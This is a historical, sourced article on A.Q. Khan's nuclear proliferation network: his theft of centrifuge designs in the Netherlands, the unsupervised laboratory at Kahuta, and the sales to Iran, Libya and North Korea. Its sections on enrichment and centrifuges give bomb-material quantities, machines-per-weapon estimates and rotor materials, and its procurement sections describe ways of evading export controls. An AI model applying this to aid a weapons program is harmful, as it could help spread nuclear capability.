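# The A.Q. Khan network and proliferation by insiders of a state weapons program

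## Khan, the gas centrifuge and the outline of the affair

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who ran his country's uranium enrichment laboratory for twenty-five years and, from the 1980s on, sold its technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The trade became public within about four months. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities stopped the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Libya, and found centrifuge parts listed on the manifest as used machine parts. On 19 December Libya announced that it had a secret nuclear programme and would give it up. Khan (2004), speaking in English on Pakistani television on 4 February, took responsibility for the sales and asked the nation's pardon. PBS NewsHour's *Pakistani President Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004) reported the next day that President Pervez Musharraf had pardoned him. A week after the broadcast,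 President George W. Bush gave an official American account in *Remarks at the National Defense University* (2004), describing Khan as the director of an international smuggling network, its leading scientific mind and its main salesman.

### Why enriched uranium is the hard part

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction that drives reactors and bombs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), and anything above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched. Weapons designers want about 90 per cent. *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026), an Associated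 Press explainer carried by WTOP, adds that a crude bomb is possible at 60 per cent, though it would be heavy.

The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemistry, so no reagent will separate them. A plant has to use their difference in weight, about one per cent, and repeat the process many times on a large amount of material. The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that making one kilogram of 93 per cent enriched uranium takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium. He estimates that an implosion bomb needs about 25 kilograms of the enriched product and the simpler but less efficient gun type about 50. One implosion bomb therefore requires nearly six tonnes of natural uranium.

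The simplest bomb is a modest piece of engineering compared with enriching the uranium for it. The United States dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having tested the design. Even a simple bomb is not easy to build, and a warhead small enough for a missile is much harder, but a state that can't get the uranium has no use for a bomb design. The other route to a bomb, plutonium, takes a reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium from spent fuel. Holdren judges the extraction technology more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than uranium enrichment. A person who can supply enrichment can therefore supply the main thing that most would-be nuclear states lack.

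Holdren's calculations also show that most of the work of enrichment comes in the early stages, when there is the most uranium-238 to remove. Enriching uranium to the 5 per cent used in power stations takes about 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent. The same machines can enrich to either level, so a government that buys them can always say they are for electricity, as Iran always has.

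### The centrifuge and Pakistan's two models

A gas centrifuge has a thin upright cylinder, called the rotor, that spins inside a casing at tens of thousands of turns a minute. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride, a uranium compound that becomes a gas at moderate temperatures. The spin pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre very slightly richer in uranium-235. The machine runs continuously, with one pipe drawing off the richer gas and another the poorer gas.

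A single centrifuge does little enrichment, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. The richer stream from each machine goes forward to the next stage and the poorer stream goes back to the previous one. Adding stages raises the enrichment, and adding machines at each stage raises the quantity. A plant that can supply a weapons programme therefore needs thousands of near-identical machines, all built to fine tolerances. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), Albright and Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security count roughly a hundred different components in each machine. A plant with 10,000 machines thus needs about a million pieces, and anyone selling one needs many workshops to make them.

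A centrifuge hall is easy to miss because it can sit in an ordinary industrial building and uses little power. By Holdren's figures, modern centrifuges could enrich the uranium for one implosion bomb with 500,000 to 750,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what fifty to seventy American households use in a year. Older centrifuges need more, but still far less than the earlier method of pumping the gas through porous barriers.

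Pakistan deployed two centrifuge models in large numbers, the P-1 and then the P-2. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) traces them to two German designs, the G-1 and the G-2. Khan had handled these designs while working for a contractor of Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment company, and he copied Urenco's drawings and took them home. The P-1 has an aluminium rotor, and the P-2 has one of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. A centrifuge separates much better the faster its wall moves, but a rotor that spins too fast for its material breaks apart. The steel rotor can spin faster, so each P-2 does more separation work than a P-1, though it is harder to make.

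The change of model had a side effect. As Khan's laboratory moved to the P-2 it had P-1 machines and parts that it no longer needed, and Laufer takes this surplus to be the likely source of what he first sold abroad. (Inspectors in Libya labelled the same two models L-1 and L-2.)

### Machines per bomb

Albright and Hinderstein estimated that the 10,000 P-2 centrifuges Libya ordered would produce enough uranium for about ten weapons a year, or roughly one per 1,000 machines. They estimated that the 500 P-1 centrifuges in the network's initial shipments to Iran could produce about a quarter of a weapon's worth a year, or roughly one weapon per 2,000 machines.

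With those two ratios, one can convert any consignment into an equivalent number of bombs. Libya's first delivery, in 1997, consisted of 20 assembled P-1 machines and parts for 200 more, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) final overview of the Libyan case.

| Sale | Machines | Bombs' worth of uranium a year, on paper | Time to one bomb |
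|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, mid-1990s | 500 P-1 | 0.25 | 4 years |
| Libya, delivered 1997 | 220 P-1 | 0.11 | 9 years |
| Libya, ordered from 2000 | 10,000 P-2 | 10 | 5 weeks |

Libya's large order had forty times the enrichment capacity of the Iranian shipment. It was for twenty times as many centrifuges, each with twice the capacity.

These figures are theoretical, but they can be checked independently using separative work units, which measure how much enrichment a plant does. Holdren gives 202 units for a kilogram of 93 per cent uranium, so a 25-kilogram bomb takes about 5,000. To make one bomb a year with the number of machines Albright and Hinderstein give, each P-2 would have to do 5 units a year and each P-1 about 2.5. But Holdren credits the oldest Iranian centrifuges, which descend from the P-1, with only 0.8 to 1 unit a year. At that rate, a bomb a year takes 5,000 to 6,300 P-1s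 instead of 2,000, and 500 of them would produce 2 to 2.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, a tenth of a bomb at most. The early sale was therefore worth very little for producing bomb material, but a good deal more as a set of working machines to study and copy.

The same reduction may well apply to the P-2, since newcomers running their first plant were unlikely to reach its rated output. But even at a third of that output, the Libyan plant would have made enough highly enriched uranium for three bombs a year.

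Laufer's chronology records a belief that Khan agreed in 1987 to help Iran build a plant of 50,000 P-1 centrifuges, which at 2,000 machines a bomb would be a larger enterprise than Libya's. But Iran would mostly have had to build that plant itself. The network undertook to supply Libya with a complete plant, ready to run, including the feed and withdrawal stations, piping and drive systems. It would also supply a workshop for making more centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein note that states or large corporations in industrial countries normally take on such turnkey contracts. They thought that Libya, left alone, could have had the plant assembled in four or five years.

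The IAEA found that the P-2 components reaching Libya from December 2002 included no rotating parts, and without rotors they could not have enriched uranium. Iran bought far less but carried on by itself for decades, and WTOP's explainer gives its last reported stock as 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The table therefore shows what the network was prepared to sell, but it is a poor guide to which customer would go furthest.

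### Two laboratories, one inspectorate and the main dates

When Khan came home at the end of 1975, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) was already working on the bomb under Munir Ahmad Khan, who was no relation. A.Q. Khan joined the PAEC but quarrelled with it, and by July 1976 Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had given him a separate laboratory at Kahuta, near Rawalpindi, with control of all enrichment work. President Zia ul-Haq renamed the laboratory Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) in 1981, and it still has that name.

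The two bodies competed from then on. KRL produced the enriched uranium, but Laufer credits the PAEC with Pakistan's first generation of weapons, although Khan is popularly called the father of the bomb. The rivalry was also personal. Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*, a collection of specialists' posts on the case, includes a piece by the analyst Michael Krepon on what he calls the battle of the Khans. The feud even appeared in the bomb blueprints that Libya bought, which reportedly carried a handwritten remark that "Munir's bomb would be bigger".

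The IAEA is the UN-linked agency that checks whether states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. Its routine inspections start from what a government declares. Libya declared a research reactor but not its centrifuges, so for years the agency did not inspect them. After December 2003 the agency gained far wider access, and its reports are the best available evidence on the Libyan purchases.

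The IAEA uses two similar phrases to grade a state's account. "Consistent" with its findings means that the account fits everything the inspectors know. "Not inconsistent" is weaker and means that the inspectors lacked the information to confirm the account but had nothing credible against it. The IAEA found Libya's description of the P-2 order consistent with its findings, but it found Libya's account of an earlier deal with Khan, around 1990, only "not inconsistent".

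The dates below come from Laufer and the IAEA, except the last, which is from DW's *'Father' of Pakistan's atomic bomb dies at 85* (2021).

- **1972:** Khan joins FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that works for Urenco's Dutch partner.
- **1974:** India tests a nuclear device in May; in September Khan writes to Bhutto offering his services.
- **December 1975:** Khan leaves for Pakistan with copied centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers.
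- **July 1976:** He founds the laboratory that becomes KRL.
- **1987:** The network makes its first known offer to Iran.
- **1997:** Libya receives its first centrifuges; transfers to North Korea probably start at about this time.
- **September 2000:** Libya receives two P-2 machines and then orders 5,000, later 10,000.
- **March 2001:** Musharraf forces Khan out of KRL.
- **October 2003 to February 2004:** The BBC China seizure, Libya's renunciation, Khan's confession and his pardon.
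- **October 2021:** Khan dies in Islamabad aged 85, twelve years after the end of his house arrest.

### Who let him, who knew, who waited

In his televised confession, Khan said that "there was never ever any kind of authorization for these activities by the government." Four years later he told the news agency AFP that he had saved his country by taking "the whole blame on myself", which is hard to reconcile with his having acted alone. Neither statement is strong evidence on its own, because he made the first in government custody and the second while still under house arrest and with a strong motive to clear his name. Albright and Hinderstein reported that many experts doubted the confession from the start and saw it as a way to spare Islamabad embarrassment.

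A government can be responsible for such a trade without ordering it, if its officials approve a sale, tolerate it or fail to check. The New York Times, reporting from Pakistan in 2004, found it implausible that a scientist had shipped top-secret components out of the country without the army's knowledge. That is a reasonable suspicion about a military state's most closely guarded laboratory, but it does not show which officers, if any, knew about the sales to each of the three customers.

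Foreign governments also knew about the network. Bush said that American and British intelligence officers had pieced the picture together "over several years", following the network's transactions, recording its members' conversations and penetrating its operations. He presented this as a success, and Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* noted that he did so while the same services were under scrutiny for the weapons they had failed to find in Iraq. But if they had been inside the network for years, it had kept selling while they watched. Albright and Hinderstein date the partial penetration to 2000 at the latest, and the seizure came in October 2003. In between, Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, received a bomb design and began taking delivery of parts.

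There had been earlier chances to stop Khan. Laufer records that in the late 1970s and early 1980s, before Khan had sold anything to anyone, American officials twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him so that they could keep monitoring him.

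## How Khan became an insider whom nobody supervised

Khan used an ordinary job in Amsterdam to collect centrifuge secrets, which gave the Dutch grounds to arrest him. He later abused his position in Pakistan too, this time as head of the laboratory. Both times he was an insider, meaning someone who has authorised access to a protected programme and uses that access against the programme's rules.

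### What makes someone an insider

By that definition, an insider must both have access to the programme and betray it. A burglar who climbs the fence of a centrifuge plant has no authorised access, and a better fence may stop him. An official who ships centrifuges abroad on secret orders has access and may be breaking his country's published law, but he isn't betraying the programme, because its leaders ordered the shipments. If Pakistan's generals ordered Khan's sales, as he sometimes claimed, he was acting for them and wasn't an insider in this sense. He may have had orders for some customers and not others.

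A whistle-blower often has the same access as an insider and may break the same secrecy rules, but he reports wrongdoing to somebody who could stop it, whereas the insider hopes to go unstopped. Khan's Dutch employer, FDO, had both Khan and a whistle-blower on its staff, and it dismissed the whistle-blower.

A spy can also be an insider, because "spy" describes whom a person works for and "insider" describes how he gets at the secrets. Khan became both at FDO. He wrote to Prime Minister Bhutto to offer his services. *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), by the BBC's Corera, says he then travelled to Pakistan, where his hosts told him to go back and get the plans. He returned to his job at FDO.

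### How a man with a low clearance saw the designs

FDO belonged to the engineering group VMF-Stork and worked for UCN, Urenco's Dutch partner, which had its enrichment plant at Almelo. Khan joined as a metallurgist in May 1972. The Ministry of Economic Affairs had rated his post as one of low sensitivity, so the domestic security service, the BVD, did only a simple records check on him, which turned up nothing against him. The interior minister gave this account to the intelligence committee of the Dutch lower house, according to Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979), and added that the job had not brought Khan into contact with vital data.

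Within a week of starting the job, Khan was visiting the Almelo plant. Laufer notes that he had no official clearance for the plant and went back many times with his employers' consent.

Khan's best opportunity came in late 1974, when UCN needed documents on the two German centrifuge designs translated into Dutch. UCN gave the work to Khan, who had studied in both West Berlin and Delft, and left him unsupervised with the papers for 16 days. The minister put it at two weeks and indicated that this had only come to light later. Khan had written to Bhutto that September, so he had probably already offered Pakistan his services by then.

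Khan also took reports home for his wife to translate, some of them marked confidential. VPRO Argos' *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005) gives extracts from a secret report that officials wrote in July 1979 and that journalists at a Dutch radio programme obtained. FDO needed English versions of some reports on making parts for the 4M, then the most modern Dutch centrifuge, and Khan offered his wife as translator. The FDO manager who later listed what the couple had translated was both head of personnel and security inspector.

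This makes the origins of the machines that Khan sold less clear. Laufer traces the P-1 and P-2 to the German designs, while VPRO Argos, citing the trade journalist Mark Hibbs, reported that Iran and Libya had received 4M technology through Pakistan. Khan had handled papers on all of these machines, so his access does not help decide between the two accounts.

He also left with contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials, which may have been as valuable as the drawings. In a December debate in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1979), the Labour MP Tam Dalyell argued that the physics of a nuclear explosion was no longer secret. He said that a country with little industry lacked the metallurgy and engineering, and above all the knowledge of where to buy parts it could not make.

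Evidence from Iran suggests that Khan took centrifuge drawings from Urenco, though Dutch ministers long doubted it. As late as January 2006 the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told a Tweede Kamer debate that Khan had "probably" taken no blueprints, only contacts and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. But Corera reports that when a British inspector who had once worked at Urenco saw Iran's centrifuges in 2003, he found them identical, to the millimetre, to models he remembered from nearly thirty years before. Even a good metallurgist could not have memorised the tolerances of a hundred components. *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack 2012) reports that later in 2003 Iran handed over original centrifuge drawings that Khan had supplied.

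A stricter check in 1972 might not have kept Khan out. He later said he had decided to go home because of Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971, which he watched from Belgium, and India's nuclear test in May 1974, two years after the BVD had looked into him. Stricter vetting could hardly have detected an intention he had not yet formed, but a rule against unsupervised work at Almelo would have hindered him whatever his intentions were.

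### The photographer and the verdict

Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, is the only colleague known to have raised the alarm. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), the interior ministry's review of how he was treated, sets out what officials could establish. In mid-1975, by Veerman's account, Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman telephoned the parent company anonymously that year to report a foreign colleague, and telephoned again when he noticed no response. In 1976 he raised the matter with his manager, but only in general terms, because he knew that the manager got on well with Khan. In September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, Veerman gave a detailed account to the company's management, with a BVD officer present.

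In 1977 Khan wrote to Veerman from abroad asking for photographs of items that were state secrets. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. He later told the BVD that a director had advised burning it because it would be dangerous for the firm if the police found it. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job the following July. The national ombudsman found in 1986 that the dismissal had no direct connection with what he had told the BVD. In 2020 the Dutch whistle-blowers' authority found it likely that his reports to his employer had played a part. Both findings can be right, because they concern reports to different people. Veerman's accounts of the dates varied, and the ministry could not establish whether he had named Khan in his first calls.

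Officials acted on their own suspicions in October 1975. A security officer at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had Khan moved off centrifuge work, and the BVD made a second inquiry, which failed to show that he had obtained anything vital. In December he left for Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and sent his resignation by post. Responsibility was divided between two ministries. Economic Affairs had to protect the centrifuge project, while the Interior Ministry answered only for the quality of the vetting. Members of the Tweede Kamer committee said in 1979 that they could find no such sharp division in the decree governing the security services. They also objected that the government had assigned civil servants to look for other civil servants' mistakes.

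The government published one version of the resulting inquiry in 1980 and kept another secret until December 2005. In the published version, officials wrote that they could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them on. They did think it plausible that Pakistan had acquired sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time, according to the archive Kernenergie in Nederland. In the secret version, they concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO possessed. The government released this version at parliament's request, as the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005).

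Dutch prosecutors never brought the theft itself to trial. They opened a case in 1981, and on 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. His offence was writing two letters asking for classified information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). The appeal court quashed the conviction because the summons had gone to an address where he was not living. Laufer dates the reversal to 1985, but the justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, told parliament in 2006 that it happened in 1983, which would mean the appeal was decided less than seven weeks after the sentence.

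In June 1986 the prosecutors decided not to prosecute Khan again because Pakistan would not extradite him, a new summons might fail like the first, and the events were more than ten years old. Donner defended the decision as not unwise and pointed out that the appeal judges had left the substance of the verdict alone. The Socialist MP Krista van Velzen replied that Khan had since been back in the Netherlands several times, sometimes with permission. Kernenergie in Nederland lists at least three permitted visits on humanitarian grounds and an expulsion in December 1988. Nobody can check the prosecutors' reasoning in full because the criminal file is gone. Donner thought that clerks had probably destroyed it in a routine clearance in the 1990s.

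### A laboratory that answered to its director

Khan had to get round other people's rules at FDO, but KRL had few rules. He had found it hard to work under anyone, including the PAEC's chairman, and he no longer had to after Bhutto gave him autonomy in 1976. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier and nuclear expert who is no relation, told the Los Angeles Times that A.Q. Khan "asked for and received autonomy and an unlimited budget." Nobody imposed an audit on the laboratory for its first 23 years, until after Musharraf's coup of October 1999.

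An audit could have found many signs of corruption. Investigators from Pakistan's National Accountability Bureau eventually established that Khan owned several expensive houses and held $8 million in accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. They suspected him of taking kickbacks from suppliers and of ordering more than he needed so that he could skim off part of the payment. Laufer cites reports that in the mid-1980s he was ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's own programme required. Anyone who compared the deliveries with the installed machines should have noticed the surplus, which Khan could also sell.

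Secrecy protected Khan from his own government as well as from foreigners. KRL could not buy centrifuge parts openly, so it smuggled them, which Pakistan considered lawful. It used front companies, middlemen and payments abroad, arranged so that foreign customs officers could not trace them. A Pakistani accountant could not easily have traced them either, because a payment to a trader in Dubai looks much the same whether the goods are coming in or going out.

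KRL did not guard its technical secrets very carefully. From 1987 its staff published papers on centrifuge design that Western governments would have classified, including specifications for machines made of maraging steel, the alloy used in the P-2 rotor. A 1991 paper described how to etch the lubricating grooves of the bottom bearing. Somebody in Islamabad may have approved the papers, but it seems more likely that KRL published them without asking, to advertise itself.

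The PAEC's engineers understood KRL's work and were the obvious people to check it, but the two bodies were feuding, so any complaint from the PAEC would have sounded like envy. *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon, 2012), drawing on Feroz Khan's history of the Pakistani bomb, recounts how Zia made things worse by playing the two directors against each other. According to the same history, when the government was choosing a team for the nuclear tests of May 1998, A.Q. Khan reportedly wrote to the prime minister mocking the PAEC's people as "carpenters and blacksmiths" and proposing a joint team under his own command. The army chief gave the job to the PAEC, but after A.Q. Khan protested, he placated him by letting him attend with a few of his staff.

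By then he was very hard to discipline. The state had named the laboratory after him and given him its highest civilian honour in 1996 and again in 1999. In 1987, while Pakistan was officially silent about its bomb, he boasted of it to an Indian journalist who goaded him by suggesting that it didn't exist. Two years later his authorised biography was so frank about the programme's military purpose that the authorities removed it from bookshops and briefly jailed the author. Khan remained director after both incidents. Even when his investigators had evidence of corruption, President Musharraf chose to let Khan's contract lapse in March 2001 and give him a grander title.

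No outsider had the right to inspect KRL's accounts, count the machines in store or ask where the rest had gone. Khan was still observed, since KRL had military staff and some of them travelled with him to North Korea.

### Why he did it

Khan's theft and his sales need separate explanations, because the theft served Pakistan and most of the sales did not. His motive for the theft is fairly clear. He wanted Pakistan to be able to counter India, and he wanted to be the man who made that possible. Even in his letter to Bhutto, according to Pollack, he complained about a steel mill that had turned him down for a job in 1967.

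Khan took money for the sales, but the sums from the first deal were small. Iran paid about $3 million in 1987, and by Corera's account Khan received less than a quarter of it. In a December 2003 letter to his wife, Khan put his share at $1 million. Libya agreed to pay roughly $100 million, though much of that must have gone to suppliers and workshops. Corera doubts that greed was Khan's main motive, because he could have grown very rich from kickbacks on Pakistan's own programme without the risks of selling abroad. That is a good argument against money as the sole motive, but it doesn't rule money out, since wealthy people often want more.

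Pollack attributes Khan's conduct to a craving for admiration. Khan's website listed the buildings that bore his name and 63 gold medals awarded to him between 1984 and 2003. According to a summary of his interrogation that Pakistani intelligence gave to foreign governments, some of the Iranian and Libyan money went to his charitable and educational projects. His former psychiatrist thought that he gave so that he could drive past a building with his name on it. A craving for admiration explains well what he did with the money, but it explains the sales less well, because they had to stay secret and so could not win him admiration, except perhaps from the buyers.

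Religious solidarity seems to have had little to do with Khan's choice of customers, though observers suspected it early on. In the 1979 Commons debate, years before Khan sold anything, Dalyell feared that Pakistan would share a bomb with Colonel Gaddafi or "an ayatollah", and Libya and Iran did later become customers. But North Korea, another customer, is not a Muslim country, and the Muslim buyers had to pay. An offer to Iraq in 1990, if the memorandum that records it is genuine, had a price of $150 million. Scott Kemp, a centrifuge specialist then at Princeton, told Pollack that Khan was "consciously selling junk", including rejected drawings and broken parts. In 2004 Khan wrote to the Pakistani authorities that he had never seriously believed the Iranians and Libyans capable of mastering the technology. Pollack suspects that the network's unidentified fourth customer was India, on circumstantial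 evidence such as the close likeness between an Indian centrifuge and the P-2. If he is right, religious solidarity cannot explain Khan's sales.

Corera gives most weight to Khan's resentment. Western governments had tried from the late 1970s to stop Pakistan's programme, and he believes Khan came to hate a club of nuclear states telling others what they could not have, and wanted to break it. The dates fit rather well, since the Amsterdam court convicted Khan in November 1983 and his first known offer to a foreign state, at a meeting with Libyan officials, came in January 1984. But another explanation fits them equally well. By Khan's account, KRL was producing enough highly enriched uranium for weapons by early 1983, so his main task was finished and his network had less to do.

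Resentment probably made the sales feel justified to Khan, and vanity gave him uses for the money, but every known recipient paid in cash or missiles, so it is hard to believe he would have helped them for nothing. His contempt for the buyers also helped him excuse himself. He thought Iran and Libya would fail, and he reasoned that North Korea, which already had plutonium bombs, would be no more dangerous with uranium.

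### Fuchs and Mahmood

Klaus Fuchs is a clear example of an insider. A German-born physicist and a communist, he joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence. British security officers had cleared him despite knowing of reports that he was a communist. In 1944 he went to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, with full authorisation. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, weeks before its first test. He took almost no money for the secrets. He confessed in 1950 and was sentenced to fourteen years in prison.

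Fuchs differed from Khan most in what his access let him do. He knew the design of the bomb better than Khan ever did, but he could hand over only information, and other people could end his access whenever they chose. At KRL, Khan could ship machines, and because he also controlled the stores and the purchasing, the person responsible for noticing a missing centrifuge worked for him. Fuchs served one state out of conviction, which limited the damage to a single, though formidable, recipient, whereas Khan had no such reason to stop at one customer.

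Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood is a borderline case of an insider. He led the PAEC's enrichment project until Khan displaced him, and later worked on reactors. He retired in 1999 and set up a charity that operated in Afghanistan under the Taliban. In August 2001 he and another retired PAEC scientist met Osama bin Laden there and discussed nuclear weapons, among other things. By then Mahmood had no authorised access, only the knowledge he had gained from it earlier. A definition that excluded him would miss a good part of the problem. It would also exclude Khan himself, who kept supplying Libya after losing his laboratory in March 2001. It makes sense to count past access for as long as the knowledge or contacts gained from it remain useful.

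Mahmood also fits the religious motive that people attributed to Khan better than Khan does. He reportedly believed that Pakistan's nuclear capability belonged to the whole Muslim community, and there is no sign that he was trying to make money from the meeting. But his recipient had no uranium and no industry, and Mahmood's experience was in reactors and uranium, not weapon design. Pakistani authorities detained him that October, questioned him and released him without charge.

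## How the supply network worked

Unlike Mahmood, who had only what he remembered to give bin Laden, Khan could offer his customers centrifuges and the services of the traders, engineers and shipping agents who had supplied Pakistan since the mid-1970s.

### Between a state programme and a black market

A proliferation network is a group of people and firms in several countries, with different employers, who sell the means of making nuclear weapons and hide what the goods are for. In a state procurement programme, officials direct the buying and their own government is the only customer. Iraq ran a large programme of this kind in the 1980s. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick 2007) describes how Iraqi diplomatic bags carried lists of wanted equipment, the security services moved the money, and Iraqi buyers secretly acquired half of a German machine maker.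 The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* describes a more recent case, of Pakistani trading companies whose customers include both the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and Khan Research Laboratories.

In an open black market, sellers offer what they have to whoever will pay, and nobody takes responsibility for supplying everything a plant needs. In 1983, for example, the German trader Alfred Hempel diverted about 15 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water to India. Some reactors need heavy water, but it was the only commodity Hempel could get for India, which had to find the other things it needed elsewhere.

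The Khan network could put together a whole enrichment plant, as a state programme can, but it sold to several governments. Fitzpatrick, who edited a study of the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, places Khan's dealings on a spectrum of state involvement. At one end, Pakistan authorised and paid for his purchases for its own programme. At the other, his sales to Libya were almost entirely private business. Much of the trade broke no law, because the sellers used gaps in national export rules.

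Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, Khan's main organiser in Dubai, told Malaysian investigators that the network was loose, with no rigid hierarchy, head or deputy head (Royal Malaysia Police, *Press Release by Inspector General of Police*, 2004). Tahir had an obvious interest in denying that he was anyone's deputy, but Fitzpatrick describes the network similarly. Some middlemen started deals without Khan, and several European firms that supplied Pakistan also supplied Iraq. Khan also worked outside the network, dealing with North Korea independently of his foreign associates, according to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (2009).

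### From importing to exporting

Pakistan could not make centrifuge parts in the 1970s, so Khan bought them. He later boasted, in a passage the Acronym Institute quotes, that a country unable to make sewing needles had set out to buy everything it needed "in the open market". He said the foreign sellers "literally begged us to buy their equipment."

*The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reports that two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished steel rotor tubes to Pakistan. The Dutch government had asked them not to but had no specific ban to invoke. Pakistan's agents often paid well above the market price, and its embassies sent goods home in diplomatic pouches. Henk Slebos, a Dutch engineer who had studied with Khan at Delft, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies, according to The Rag Blog's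 *Time Is Not On Our Side*. When governments began to control complete units, Pakistan bought components and the machines to make them, so Khan's buyers had years of practice in splitting a suspicious order into many that looked ordinary.

By the mid-1980s this buying organisation had less to do for Pakistan, and Khan could sell the surplus P-1s and the extra parts he was ordering. Breivik and Toft report that Western intelligence services noticed the doubled orders but couldn't explain them, apparently because they assumed he was buying only for Pakistan. Albright and Hinderstein think he exported partly for profit and partly to give his foreign collaborators more business.

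The exports used the same people and much of the same route as Pakistan's imports. Tahir told the police that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to forward two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir transferred them in Dubai to an Iranian-owned merchant ship. An Iranian paid with two briefcases of cash, which went to the flat Khan used as a guesthouse. Pakistan meanwhile kept importing, and Khan was still placing orders with one German supplier in 2001. An outsider who saw a purchase could not easily tell whether it was for Kahuta or for a customer.

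Khan supplied Iran from old stock and filled Libya's first order in 1997 the same way. But Libya then ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, and KRL had no such surplus. Fitzpatrick says the size of this order forced Khan to turn his organisation into a full-service private business. Workshops abroad now had to make the parts, many of which never passed through Pakistan.

### The people and what they did

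Tahir, a Sri Lankan, took over his family's trading company in Dubai when his father died in 1985. He won a contract to sell air conditioners to KRL and through it met Khan and his European suppliers. His company dealt in computers, and Breivik and Toft say it was also a front for shipments and money transfers. Albright and Hinderstein call him the chief organiser of the sales to Iran and Libya. Khan reportedly treated him like a son and paid for his wedding in Dubai, the only time most of the network's members were in the same place.

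Inside KRL, Mohammed Farooq handled overseas purchasing and, later, sales. He is easily confused with S. M. Farouq, an Indian-born businessman in Dubai who was Tahir's uncle and made the first contacts with Iran.

Most of the others were European engineers whom Khan had known for decades. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had parts made by several European companies and sent to Dubai, according to Tahir. His son Marco bought machine tools through his own firm, and another son, Urs, supervised production in Malaysia. Gotthard Lerch, a German, had worked for Leybold Heraeus, a maker of vacuum equipment that had supplied several secret nuclear programmes. He brought in the South African side through Gerhard Wisser, a German who owned Krisch Engineering there. Wisser involved his employee Daniel Geiges and Johan Meyer, who ran an engineering company called Tradefin. Tahir also alleged that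 Lerch had tried and failed to get pipes from South Africa that Libya had already paid for.

Peter Griffin, a British engineer, had supplied Khan for about 25 years and boasted that his shipments always complied with the export controls of the day. Tahir alleged that Griffin had drawn up the plans for Workshop 1001, the factory Libya ordered to make its own centrifuge parts, and had sent Libyan technicians to Spain for training. Griffin denies any part in the sales to other countries. He won damages from a London newspaper that had alleged he was found guilty in Malaysia.

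Several of these allegations rest on what Tahir told the Malaysian police, who were keen to show that the main culprits were foreigners. Tahir also had reason to spread the blame. Meyer's and Geiges's admissions are better evidence for the South African side, and in Malaysia the police had SCOPE's delivery papers.

### The SCOPE order

In 2001 Tahir needed a manufacturer to make non-rotating aluminium parts for the Libyan centrifuges. He first planned to make them in Turkey with Gunas Jireh, an engineer who had once worked for Siemens. He then took the work to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) in Malaysia, his wife's country. SCOPE was a small company at Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, with about 30 permanent staff. It belonged to an oil-services group controlled by the son of Abdullah Badawi, who became prime minister in October 2003.

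Breivik and Toft report that Tahir signed a contract with SCOPE in December 2001 for 25,000 parts. The Royal Malaysia Police valued the order at about 13 million ringgit, then roughly $3.4 million. Breivik and Toft give the value as $13 million, which is probably a currency mistake, because SCOPE's whole turnover in 2002 was about 12 million ringgit. Their figure of 25,000 parts may be too low, because the Malaysian-made parts seized on the BBC China alone came to 25,442, and the police described them as only part of what SCOPE had delivered. The cargo included exactly 2,208 of each of three kinds of part, which suggests that it was meant for about 2,200 centrifuges, a little over a fifth of Libya's order.

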